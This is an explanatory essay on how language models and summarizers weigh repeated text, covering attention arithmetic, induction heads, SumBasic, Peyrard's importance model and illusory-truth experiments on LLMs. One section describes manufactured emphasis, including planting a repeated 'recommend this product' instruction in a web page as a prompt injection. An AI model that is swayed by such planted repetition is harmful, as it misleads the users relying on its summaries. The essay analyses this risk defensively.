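# Should a language model treat repetition in its context as evidence of importance?

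## What repetition in a prompt can mean and how a language model reads it

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. People use these models to summarize reports, answer questions from web pages and sort public comments, and the text they provide often repeats itself. Suppose someone asks a model to summarize ten documents about a town's plan to close its library on Mondays, and six contain the claim that closing would save £40,000 a year. The summary could give that claim more or less space, and could either state it as fact or attribute it to somebody. Whether the repetition should affect either choice depends on where the six documents came from and what the summary is for.

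### Five things the repetition might show

Repetition most obviously suggests that a claim is true. If six accountants went through the library's budget separately and each arrived at £40,000, their agreement is strong evidence, because people whose errors are unrelated seldom make the same one. But if six local papers reprinted one press release, they all rely on a single estimate, and the sixth paper adds almost no evidence to the first.

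Repetition can also mark what an author thinks is important. A councillor who puts a saving in the title, opening and last line of a memo wants readers to take it as the main point, and a faithful summary will lead with it even if the figure is wrong. Repetition can also indicate prevalence, which is the number of distinct people or sources who hold a view, rather than the number of times it is written down. The council can learn something about opinion in the town from letters by six residents, even if all six used the same template, but not from six letters by one resident.

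Repetition can also indicate what the model should do, rather than what it should report. A user who types "leave out people's names" at both the top and the bottom of a request probably considers that instruction important. Repetition can also set a pattern for the model to continue. If a prompt shows twenty customer reviews, each followed by a one-word label, and then a twenty-first review without one, the model is meant to supply the label. People use examples in this way to teach a model a task without retraining it.

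The right answer for one of these readings may be wrong for another. The reprinted press release is weak evidence that the story is true, but it shows that six editors thought it worth printing. The template letters are decent evidence about opinion but poor evidence about budgets. An instruction gains force when the user repeats it, but should gain none when a stranger's web page repeats it. The model should copy the format of the twenty labels, but it shouldn't label the twenty-first review positive just because the others were. All five readings can raise a passage's salience, which is the weight a model gives it when deciding what to use or report. A model that keeps only that weight, without the reason for it, can easily treat a widely printed claim as fact.

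Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which they call the illusory truth effect. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) tested a language model for the same effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, then ran a larger test on four small models. Each model read five simulated news feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed, then rated that post's claim and three unseen ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The results differed for each model. Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated claims as truer, as people do. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every scale, including importance. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, but its other ratings were slightly lower for repeated claims. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated claims slightly higher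 for truth and lower on the other scales. None of these is a frontier model, so the results do not carry over to the strongest current systems. They do show that repetition can affect a single model's ratings of truth and importance differently.

### What the model receives

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole short words, pieces of longer ones and punctuation marks. In an example from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), "potatoes" becomes "pot" and "atoes". The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

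A model's context is all the text it has for one answer, including instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. The model receives this text as a single sequence of tokens, which includes the titles and dividers between the ten library documents. Unless some of the text mentions the press release, the model has no separate record that six of the documents are based on it.

Software often chooses the documents in a prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the context before the model answers. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) uses a simple set-up in which a keyword-ranking formula scores the candidate passages and the five best go into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from those alone. Copies of a passage that matches the question will all score well, so they can fill several of the five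 places unless somebody filters them out.

Unlike text in the context, which affects one answer, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train it further on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its habits shift. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes models that preferred some kinds of source over others when facts conflicted, and that were fine-tuned to keep those preferences when one side's information appeared more than once. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the measured effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 in conflicts between government and social media sources.

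### How attention weighs copies

Most language models are transformers, networks that process the context in a stack of layers and hold a list of numbers for every token at each layer. Components called attention heads update a token's numbers using information from other tokens. In the usual design this attention is causal, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) point out in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that a question can therefore affect how the model processes a document only if it comes before the document. Their remedy was to send the whole prompt twice. When a passage is repeated, the second copy can draw on the first, but not the reverse.

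How much a head draws on each token depends on a rule called softmax. The head computes a score s for every token it can see, according to how well that token matches what the current one is looking for. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

The head outputs the average of the tokens' contents under these weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) stresses that the weights sum to one even when no position is useful. Giving more weight to one position therefore leaves less for the others.

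An idealized case, with a single attention head and each passage treated as one unit, shows how copies change a passage's share of attention. If a passage has an exponentiated score of 10 and the exponentiated scores of the other text total 90, the passage gets 10/100, or 10 percent of the attention. If four more copies are added, each with the same score, the five together get 50/(50 + 90), or about 36 percent. In general, n copies get 10n/(10n + 90), so two get 18 percent, nine get 50 percent and a hundred get 92 percent. Each further copy adds less than the one before, but the total share keeps rising, and the formula does not depend on whether a copy adds information.

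*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) separates this effect of number from the effect of similarity. In its mathematical model, one attention head searches for a relevant item among clusters of distractors. Adding a literal duplicate adds a term to the denominator, which takes weight from everything else. Making a fixed number of distractors more alike instead lowers the expected logarithm of their total weight. So a repeat draws attention by adding tokens, and a paraphrase (a reworded repeat that adds no new information) does this just as a verbatim copy does.

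Repetition changes the shares only when some passages are repeated more than others. If every passage in the example appears five times, the one in question gets 50/500, which is still 10 percent, and the head's output doesn't change. In *What Softmax Throws Away*, Yu and Ha (2026) regard this as a blind spot, because an average doesn't show how much evidence of a given kind has accumulated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the first attention layer cannot distinguish one token from a run of identical ones. A head divides a fixed total of attention, giving more to whatever takes up more of the context, rather than counting six votes for the £40,000 figure. It does this in the same way whether the figure comes from six accountants or six reprints.

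Trained models roughly follow the formula, at least at low counts. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict the attention a word or word-piece will draw by multiplying its average attention per occurrence by the number of occurrences, then rescaling so that the shares sum to one. Five copies draw five times the mass before rescaling, as in the example. In two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the predictions were typically 5 to 7 percent too low, and more than 95 percent were within 20 percent of the measured value. But the check compares averages, and a word that appeared at all in a stretch of the test text appeared only about one and a half times, so the support is limited and does not extend to fifty copies of a paragraph.

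### Where the arithmetic stops

The example gave all five copies the same score. In many current models, the score also depends on the distance between two tokens, so copies in different places receive different amounts of attention. Jain and Vedam inserted a duplicate passage at the front of the retrieved set, directly after the original, or at the end. Every placement changed which passages the model reported using, and the size of the change varied with the placement. The first token of the context often receives a great deal of attention while contributing little, and researchers call it an attention sink. Adler and colleagues found that it received roughly 40 percent of the attention in both of their models. If a sink takes 40 percent in the worked example before the passage is repeated, the single passage's share drops from 10 percent to 6, and the five copies' combined share drops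 from 36 percent to about 24.

Heads also differ in what they respond to. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that react to an opinion the user has stated. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads meet the standard test for copying repeated sequences, and none of the ten is among them. In this model, different heads handle two of the five readings above, a person's view and a pattern to continue, so a single worked example cannot represent both.

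For summaries, the most important distinction is between attention and influence, because an attention head can put weight on a token whose content has no effect on the output. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, excluding attention sinks, about a sixth of attention goes to commas, articles and line breaks 65 or more tokens back, and that these tokens carry nothing the model uses at that point.

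In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that contain a question, then one assertion repeated N times, then a cue for the answer. They proved that, for a standard transformer with an unlimited context, the model's internal state at the answer settles to a fixed value as N grows. The intuition comes from the worked example, where the head's output is a weighted average of the passage's content and the content of everything else. As the passage's share approaches 100 percent, the output approaches the passage's own content. Whether that is enough to change the answer depends on the question and the model. In their experiments, some answers changed after very few repeats, some only after many, and some did not change however often the assertion appeared.

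Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence. That seems right as a description of the mechanism, since independent evidence can in principle overcome any doubt short of certainty and copies evidently cannot. The result is less reassuring for safety, because a limit on the effect of repetition doesn't help if one or two copies are enough to change the answer.

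Duplicating a passage sometimes has no visible effect on accuracy. Jain and Vedam tested Qwen-3 8B on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. They duplicated one retrieved passage, preferably one the model had already relied on. The model got 58.5 percent right with or without the duplicate, compared with 28.5 percent when they removed the passage. The duplicate did slightly change how the model used evidence. This is a mild test because the duplicated passage usually supported the correct answer, and a second copy of a false passage could do more harm.

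### Induction heads

Researchers have traced a specific circuit for one of the five readings, repetition as a pattern to continue. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied attention heads that complete repeated sequences in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the probability of "sat", then of each following word in the sentence.

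The mechanism uses two heads in different layers, which *What Survives the Reset* (2026) illustrates with the sequence "a b c a b". At each token, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and stores its identity, so the numbers stored at "c" now include the information "preceded by b". At the final "b", a head in a later layer attends to the position marked "preceded by b", which is "c", and copies "c" to the output. None of this depends on what the tokens mean, so it works on random strings and would work equally well on a false sentence and a true one.

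Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly early in training, just as models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of that ability in models of any size. Their evidence was causal for small models, where disabling the heads weakened the ability, and mainly correlational for large ones.

Later work has narrowed this proposal. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that learning a task from examples depends mainly on a different group, function-vector heads, which encode the task as a whole. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing function-vector heads did about as little harm as disabling heads at random. However, many function-vector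 heads behaved as induction heads earlier in training. Other components also contribute to the copying that induction heads do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in one very small model, disabling the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that induction-type matching accounts for under two percent of attention on prose. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models used 13 to 15 heads for copying and reproduced random sequences less accurately as the gap between the two occurrences grew. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but the same in principle.

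The addition most relevant to summaries comes from Feucht and colleagues, who found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or names as units of meaning. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence instead of reproducing it word for word. Models can therefore repeat content without relying on its exact wording, so it is unsafe to assume that a model will fail to detect a reworded repeat just because no string of tokens matches.

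### Manufactured emphasis and repetition bias

People who want to sway a model know they can paste a sentence forty times in a few seconds. Manufactured emphasis is repetition meant to give a claim or instruction more weight than its sources warrant. For example, a campaigner might send the council six letters under six names, or the owner of a web page might plant "recommend this product" in every paragraph for any model that reads it. The planted text is also a prompt injection, which is text placed in a document so that a model will mistake it for an instruction.

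Repetition bias is a change in a model's answer caused by repeats that carry no new information. *Whose Facts Win?* uses the same name and calls the bias "clearly dangerous" because it leaves models open to attack. Repetition bias differs from manufactured emphasis, which concerns the sender's purpose, and either can occur without the other. The six newspapers that reprinted the library press release were not trying to fool anyone, yet their copies may still bias the summary. A spammer may repeat a claim forty times without changing the model's answer. A model has repetition invariance if it gives the same answer whether or not copies are present. This is plainly desirable when the question is whether the library would save £40,000, but much less clearly so when the repeated line is a user's own instruction.

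## Frequency as a sign of importance, from word counts to language models

Programs have used repetition to choose what to include in a summary since the 1950s. In *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958), the IBM researcher H. P. Luhn described a program that ran on an IBM 704 computer and scanned an article. The program scored the words and then the sentences by how often and where the words occurred, and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an "Auto-Abstract".

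Luhn's program ignored the most common words, such as "the", and generally those that occurred fewer than four times, and treated the rest as significant. Within each sentence, it looked for stretches where no more than four other words separated one significant word from the next. It scored each stretch by squaring the number of significant words and dividing by the total number of words, then gave the sentence the score of its best stretch. A seven-word stretch with four significant words scores 16/7, or about 2.3, while a six-word stretch with two scores 4/6, or about 0.7. Vanderwende, Suzuki and colleagues describe the same procedure in *Beyond SumBasic*, but write "square root" where Luhn used the square.

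Counting works because writers have to keep naming their subject. An engineer explaining a new valve will write "valve" in the description, the test results and the conclusion, because the word has few synonyms. In a companion paper, *A Statistical Approach to Mechanized Encoding and Searching of Literary Information*, Luhn argued that a writer chooses the level of detail and the words that seem likely to convey the most meaning. He admitted that writers make these choices differently, so similar ideas appear in different words, and a simple count will miss the connection. The method also assumes that writers are trying to inform somebody, as Luhn's engineers were, and have no reason to repeat a word more than the explanation requires.

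A word's total count can be a poor sign of its importance even when writers are honest. "Somewhat" and "boycott" each appeared about 1,000 times in a collection of Associated Press articles from 1989, but Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, point out that "boycott" is a much better keyword. Its occurrences are concentrated in fewer articles than chance would predict, while those of "somewhat" are spread more randomly. The number of documents a word appears in therefore provides information that its total count does not.

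### Frequent facts in human summaries

People also tend to use frequent words when they summarize, which supports Luhn's method. Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, compared 30 sets of about ten news articles with the 100-word summaries that four people had written of each set. On average, 95 percent of a set's five most frequent content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) appeared in at least one of the four summaries. Words that all four people used occurred an average of 31 times in the articles, compared with about twice for words that none of them used.

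Two texts can share words without sharing facts, so Nenkova and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 sets in which annotators had marked individual facts and linked different wordings of the same fact. The result was almost identical, with 96 percent of the five most frequent facts in each set appearing in a human summary. The correlation between how often the articles stated a fact and how many people included it in their summaries was 0.64. Squaring that gives 0.41, so repetition accounts for about two fifths of the variation, which is a lot for such a crude measure. One summarizer apparently ignored frequency and tried to cover as many topics as possible, including those the articles mentioned only once.

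Reporters and summarizers may agree about what is newsworthy, so these figures don't show that people chose facts because the articles repeated them. A count across ten articles also combines the decisions of many reporters and editors, and there is no reason to expect the same correlation when one person has pasted the same line into all ten.

### SumBasic, and what copies do to it

SumBasic, which Nenkova and Vanderwende introduced in 2005, turns frequency into a complete summarizer. Vanderwende and colleagues give it in five steps:

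1. Count how often each content word occurs and divide by the total number of content words. The result is the word's probability.
2. Score each sentence by the average probability of its content words.
3. Take the highest-scoring sentence that contains the most probable word.
4. Square the probability of every word in that sentence.
5. Return to step 2 until the summary is long enough.

Squaring a probability below one makes it smaller, so a word counts for less once the summary has used it. Vanderwende and colleagues justify the square on the grounds that a word with probability p of appearing in the summary has a probability of about p × p of appearing there twice.

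Suppose the program has to pick two of these three sentences: "The library may close." "The library will close on Mondays." "Parents oppose the plan." Of the eight content words, "library" and "close" each occur twice and have probability 0.25, and the other four have 0.125. The words in the first sentence average 0.25, those in the second 0.21 and those in the third 0.125, so the program picks "The library may close." It then squares the probabilities of "library" and "close", which drop to 0.0625. The Mondays sentence now averages 0.083 and the parents sentence still averages 0.125, so the program adds "Parents oppose the plan." Without the squaring, it would have added the Mondays sentence and mentioned the closure twice. The squaring avoids that repetition, but the summary leaves out Mondays.

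Summaries of real articles get noticeably worse without this kind of adjustment. Nenkova and colleagues used a harsher version that cuts a word's probability to 0.0001 once the summary has used it. In ten summaries, they found 3 repeated facts with the adjustment and 13 without it. Removing it also lowered a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries from 0.280 to 0.252.

The adjustment reduces repetition in the summary, but it doesn't stop copies in the source from raising a sentence's rank. Suppose an opponent of the library plan pastes "Parents oppose the plan" into the source until it appears four times. Its words now have a probability of 4/17, or 0.24, compared with 0.12 for "library" and "close", so SumBasic picks it first. A two-sentence summary contains the same sentences as before in the opposite order, but a one-sentence summary no longer mentions the closure. If the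 sentence appears eight times, its words still have a probability of 0.076 after squaring, compared with 0.069 for "library" and "close", so SumBasic prints it twice. The harsher version would avoid printing it twice but would still put it first, because both versions count the copies before choosing any sentences.

Vanderwende and colleagues later adapted the program to answer a request, such as identifying the world's top banana producers. They gave words in the request nine times the weight of word frequency in the documents, a setting they chose by testing on earlier data. In the 2005 test set, the leading word came from the request for 618 sentence choices and from frequency alone for 22. In 2006 it came from the request for all 600. The system ranked first of 22 in a comparison of their summaries' content with that of human summaries. So a clear request removes much of the need to guess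 importance from repetition.

### Peyrard's definition of importance

These programs all used frequency in place of a definition of importance. Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, objected that repetition merely correlates with importance in the standard test collections, and that simple attacks expose the difference. He proposed defining importance in terms of three quantities.

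Peyrard treats a text as a collection of semantic units, or atomic pieces of information, each with a share of the whole. Call unit i's share of the source documents d_i, its share of the summary s_i, and its share of what the reader already knows k_i. Then:

redundancy = Σ s_i log s_i

relevance = Σ s_i log d_i

informativeness = −Σ s_i log k_i

A summary's score is α × relevance + β × informativeness − redundancy, where α and β are weights. Relevance is high when the summary covers the units that dominate the source, and informativeness is high when it covers units the reader doesn't know. Redundancy is lowest when the summary gives every unit equal space.

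A good summary should then give each unit space in proportion to its importance:

importance of unit i = (1/C) × d_i^α / k_i^β

C is the number that makes the shares add to one. Peyrard derives this form from four requirements. If two units are equally prominent in the source, the less familiar one must be more important, and if they are equally familiar, the more prominent one must be more important. The other two requirements are that information adds up in the usual way and that the shares sum to one.

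Here is the formula applied to a made-up set of documents about the library, with α and β both set to 1. The last column shows what happens if somebody pastes in the savings claim until it appears 60 times.

| Claim | Mentions in the source | Share of reader's knowledge | Importance | Importance after pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing would save £40,000 | 6 | 0.8 | 16% | 65% |
| Parents object | 3 | 0.1 | 63% | 26% |
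| The roof leaks | 1 | 0.1 | 21% | 9% |

Peyrard's framework improves on SumBasic by accounting for what the reader already knows. It also covers update summaries, which are for people who have read an earlier batch of documents. The framework treats that batch as the reader's knowledge, so a fact that appeared often in it loses importance. Similarly, if a user read documents before pasting them into a model's context, the most frequent claim is the least important to that user because they have mostly heard it already.

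The last column shows that the definition alone doesn't protect against repetition. If d_i is a frequency, the requirement about prominence means that copying a unit must raise its score. But Peyrard also allows other readings, in which d_i could be how likely the source is to imply a unit or how much the unit contributes to the overall meaning. Pasting a sentence sixty times changes neither. The weak point is therefore the estimate of d_i, and frequency was the easy way to get one. Peyrard reports that his quantities correlate well with human judgments even under simplifying assumptions, but agreement on ordinary texts can't show how the formula would behave on manipulated ones.

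### What language models keep when space runs out

A language model summarizes without any stated formula for importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred which information 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, treat as important by having them summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The study assumed that a sensible summarizer drops the least important material first as the word limit shrinks. The documents were 200 clinical-trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

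To track what the summaries kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most documents of a given kind would answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A question's score was the share of those claims that the summary supported. A question that still scored well with a ten-word summary counted as highly salient.

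In the models' summaries of clinical-trial abstracts, a study's focus and the condition it treated appeared even at ten words, while its design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. When a model summarized the same documents several times, it included much the same information each time. Models from the same company agreed no more consistently with each other on what to include than with models from elsewhere.

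The study also found that frequency, meaning the share of documents in a genre that answer a question at all, "is not in itself predictive of salience". Only 40 percent of the trial abstracts discussed biological markers and 26 percent adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered both subjects consistently. So models don't simply include whatever is usual for a genre. The finding doesn't show whether repetition within one context matters, because the measure counts an abstract that mentions adverse effects once the same as one that mentions them six times. The same method could test that directly by adding copies of one sentence to a document and checking whether the sentence survives in shorter summaries than it did before.

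The researchers also asked the models to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5. The average rank correlation between these ratings and what the same models put in their summaries was only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini had the highest correlation, at 0.56. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to what its summary will contain.

Eighteen experts also rated the questions, and their ratings correlated even less with the summaries, at 0.24 on average. Three physicians gave a trial's statistical results the top score of 5, while the models' summaries implied a score of about 2.5. Some of the gap comes from disagreement among the experts and from the difference between rating a question and writing a summary. Experts in astrophysics barely agreed with one another (0.16), though those who rated meetings agreed fairly well (0.60).

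### Honest repetition in long documents

Some documents repeat facts for good reasons, and a summarizer that discounts repeats has to handle them. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such repetition is in two collections of questions about long documents. One survey report, for example, states that 92 percent of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections in a chart on page 7, in the text beside it, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Yuan and colleagues count each extra location as a copy if it gives the same value for the same thing and establishes the fact on its own. Most copies restate the fact in other words or another form, such as a sentence that gives a number from a chart.

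In the first collection, 19.5 percent of questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as the answer's source. In the second, which supplies 15 candidate passages for each question, 28 percent of questions had an unmarked passage that was enough to establish a needed fact. Both figures are probably underestimates. A language model did the annotation, and when two people rechecked 30 questions it had labelled as having no repeats, they found repeats in 2 of the 15 from each collection. Correcting for this raises the rates to about a third, but 30 questions is a small sample for the correction.

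The rate depended heavily on the kind of document. It was 54 percent (14 of 26 questions) for financial reports and 4 percent for tutorial slides. A company's net income appears in several statements because of accounting rules and habits, and a form repeats its header on every page. An executive summary repeats a finding because the writer wants readers to remember it. None of this repetition is dishonest, but only the executive summary's is much evidence of emphasis. A rule that deletes every repeat would lose that evidence, while counting them all would treat page headers as the main point.

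Repeats also make a document easier to use. Yuan and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and hid the marked passage. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 33 percent right when the fact appeared nowhere else, and 94 percent when a repeat remained. Hiding every known instance of the repeated facts lowered the 94 percent to 53 percent, so the model could evidently answer from whichever instance was left. A system that removes repeats before the model reads the text removes these backups, which matters if the passage it keeps is a badly scanned chart and the one it drops is a clear sentence.

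### Does a repeated post seem more important?

The most direct evidence on how repetition within a context affects a model's judgments comes from psychology. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had college students rate the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Students gave higher ratings to statements that were repeated across sessions, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation of this illusory truth effect is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

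Familiarity can also make people like a thing more or consider it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. To separate this effect from familiarity's effect on perceived truth, an experiment has to collect ratings of more than truth. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* did so with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and then a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. The ratings covered truth, importance, interest and sentiment on a scale from 1 to 6.

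In this test, both people and GPT-3 rated repeated statements as truer but no more important. When the first rating was for something other than truth, the later truth rating of a statement that would otherwise have scored in the middle of the scale was higher by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. Importance ratings changed by −0.11 for people and 0.00 for GPT-3, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. When the first rating was also for truth, the second truth rating did not rise in either group.

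In a 2026 experiment with simulated social media feeds, Bouleimen and colleagues found that not all newer models follow this pattern. The model played a user who could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it, and one post appeared in all five feeds. The model gave its ratings afterwards in the same context. The researchers reused the 100 statements because they are not available online, which made it less likely that a model had seen them in training.

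Bouleimen and colleagues built ten sets of feeds for every statement and ran each set three times. They tested three open models at two temperatures each and GPT-5-nano at its fixed temperature, for a total of seven combinations and 336,000 ratings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The table shows how much higher or lower repeated claims scored than unseen ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
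|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All the differences are statistically significant except those in GPT-5-nano's truth and importance ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues classify Gemma's pattern as an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose most. They classify Qwen's pattern as a mere exposure effect because all its ratings rose, and importance rose more than truth.

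The labels simplify the results. Gemma's importance ratings rose by 0.61, which a truth effect alone does not explain, and Qwen's increases were far from uniform. Llama's drop in importance is doubtful, since a separate analysis of the average ratings found no significant change at either temperature. The safest reading is that repetition raised importance ratings substantially in two small models and had little effect on them in the other two. Unlike Gemma and Qwen, the people in the earlier experiment did not rate familiar statements as more important, though they had seen each statement only once before.

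A higher importance rating is less clearly a mistake than a higher truth rating. If a post keeps appearing in somebody's feed, other users may well be sharing it, which is a reason to think it matters to them. But sharing is not evidence for a claim such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". The increases in truth ratings, almost a point on a seven-point scale for Gemma and Qwen, are therefore more worrying.

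These figures are limited evidence about how a summarizer would behave. The experiment compares five appearances of a claim with none, so it can't show whether five have more effect than one, which is usually the question when a document contains copies. The model also reacted to the posts as it read them, so when it gave its ratings, the context could already contain its own approving comments about the repeated claim. Finally, the experiment measured ratings, which the salience study found to be only weakly related to what models put in summaries.

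Scores also depended on the surrounding material. Differences between the sets of feeds explained 25 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between statements explained 24 percent. Repetition, the choice of model and the kind of rating together explained 6.4 percent. Raising the temperature made no difference, and repeated runs gave practically identical ratings. Results can therefore vary a good deal between contexts even when the average effect is one point, and running the same prompt again won't show that variation.

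### Newer summarizers and repeated content

Recent summarizing systems handle repetition explicitly, based on different assumptions about what it means. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes a system for summarizing meetings, where people often return to a decision because it matters. The system extracts individual facts from the transcript, and a language model labels each one as a decision, an action item, an insight or context. The model also scores each fact's relevance from 1 to 10, with 9 and 10 going to decisions. The system keeps about 40 percent of the facts and groups them by similar label and score. Within each group, it merges facts that overlap in meaning and gives the merged fact the highest of their scores.

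Taking the highest score is a sensible compromise. If a chairwoman mentions a deadline four times and the model scores the mentions 6, 6, 7 and 7, the merged deadline gets a 7, whereas adding the scores would give 26. Her repetition still has a small effect, because each mention is another chance at a high score. Someone could therefore manipulate the score slightly by rewording a claim many times.

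Other researchers treat repetition as something to avoid. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) chooses key points for a summary with a determinantal point process, a mathematical rule that favours sets of dissimilar items. For two equally good points with similarity s, the rule weights the pair by 1 − s². Unrelated points get a weight of 1 and identical points get 0, so the rule never picks two identical points. With every model tested, summaries made this way covered more of the source documents than those from plain prompting. They also covered more than summaries for which the language model picked the key points itself. The rule suits a reader who wants the range of views, but it is less useful to one who wants to know which claims several sources confirmed, because it does not distinguish confirmation from copying.

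Repetition's effect in such systems is harder to measure because adding a copy shifts the other text, and position also affects the output. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal that grouped tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. In *CogBias* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that the order of two options changed the choice in 30 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and 66 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. A careful test of repetition would therefore have to vary the positions of the copies, or add unrelated text of the same length for comparison.

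A summarizer can also use repetition across documents to decide which sources to trust, but this can rank truthful sources last. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a mix of two truthful sources, four uninformative ones and one adversarial one. A rule that scored sources by majority gave the uninformative ones between 0.95 and 0.98, the adversarial one 0.14, and the truthful ones −0.17 and −0.28. The paper's own scoring method gave the truthful sources about 0.02 and all the others almost exactly zero, so the truthful sources ranked highest by a small margin.

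As a result, the majority rule's summaries scored 0.20 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 0.31 for a summary that used all seven sources without a filter and 0.36 for the paper's method. Rewarding agreement was worse than not filtering because four sources with little information outvoted the two informative ones.

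## One source with many followers

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who tries to confirm a remembered train time by recalling the same memory of the timetable. A second copy matches the first whether the story is true or false, so the match is no evidence either way. The six local papers that reprinted one press release about the library also match whether or not the release is true, but this is harder to notice because each paper has its own name and editor.

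A person who repeats a claim, unlike a printing press, may have thought about it first. Philosophers disagree about how much difference that makes.

### The guru and his followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argues that a novice choosing between experts who disagree should not always side with the larger group. His counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is right as often as the guru, so a rule that weights people by their reliability would give each of them as much weight as the guru. Goldman argues that a novice who has heard the guru and knows how the followers form their beliefs should give the followers no weight.

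His argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, X the fact that the guru believes it, and Y the fact that a follower believes it. The bar means "given". The ratio for the two beliefs together is a product:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

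The first bracket is the value of the guru's opinion alone, and the second is what the follower adds. A blind follower believes H whenever the guru does, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The follower need not be so devoted. Somebody who adopts the guru's opinions 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for true opinions and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower's agreement adds evidence only if

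P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not H)

In words, the follower must be more likely to go along with the guru when the guru is right than when he is wrong.

Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't prove that sources are independent. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. The student is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But anyone who has already seen the neighbour's answer learns nothing from the student's except whether he rolled a six.

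### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each source is right 65 percent of the time and the reader starts with even odds on a claim. One report supporting the claim multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 13/7, which brings the probability to 0.65. If two more independent sources agree, each multiplies the odds by 13/7 again, raising them to about 6.4 to 1 and the probability to about 0.865. If the other two reports are copies of the first, the odds don't change and the probability stays at 0.65.

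Each independent report adds 0.62 to the log odds, and a copy adds nothing. Ten independent reports would bring the probability to 0.998, while ten copies of one report would leave it at 0.65.

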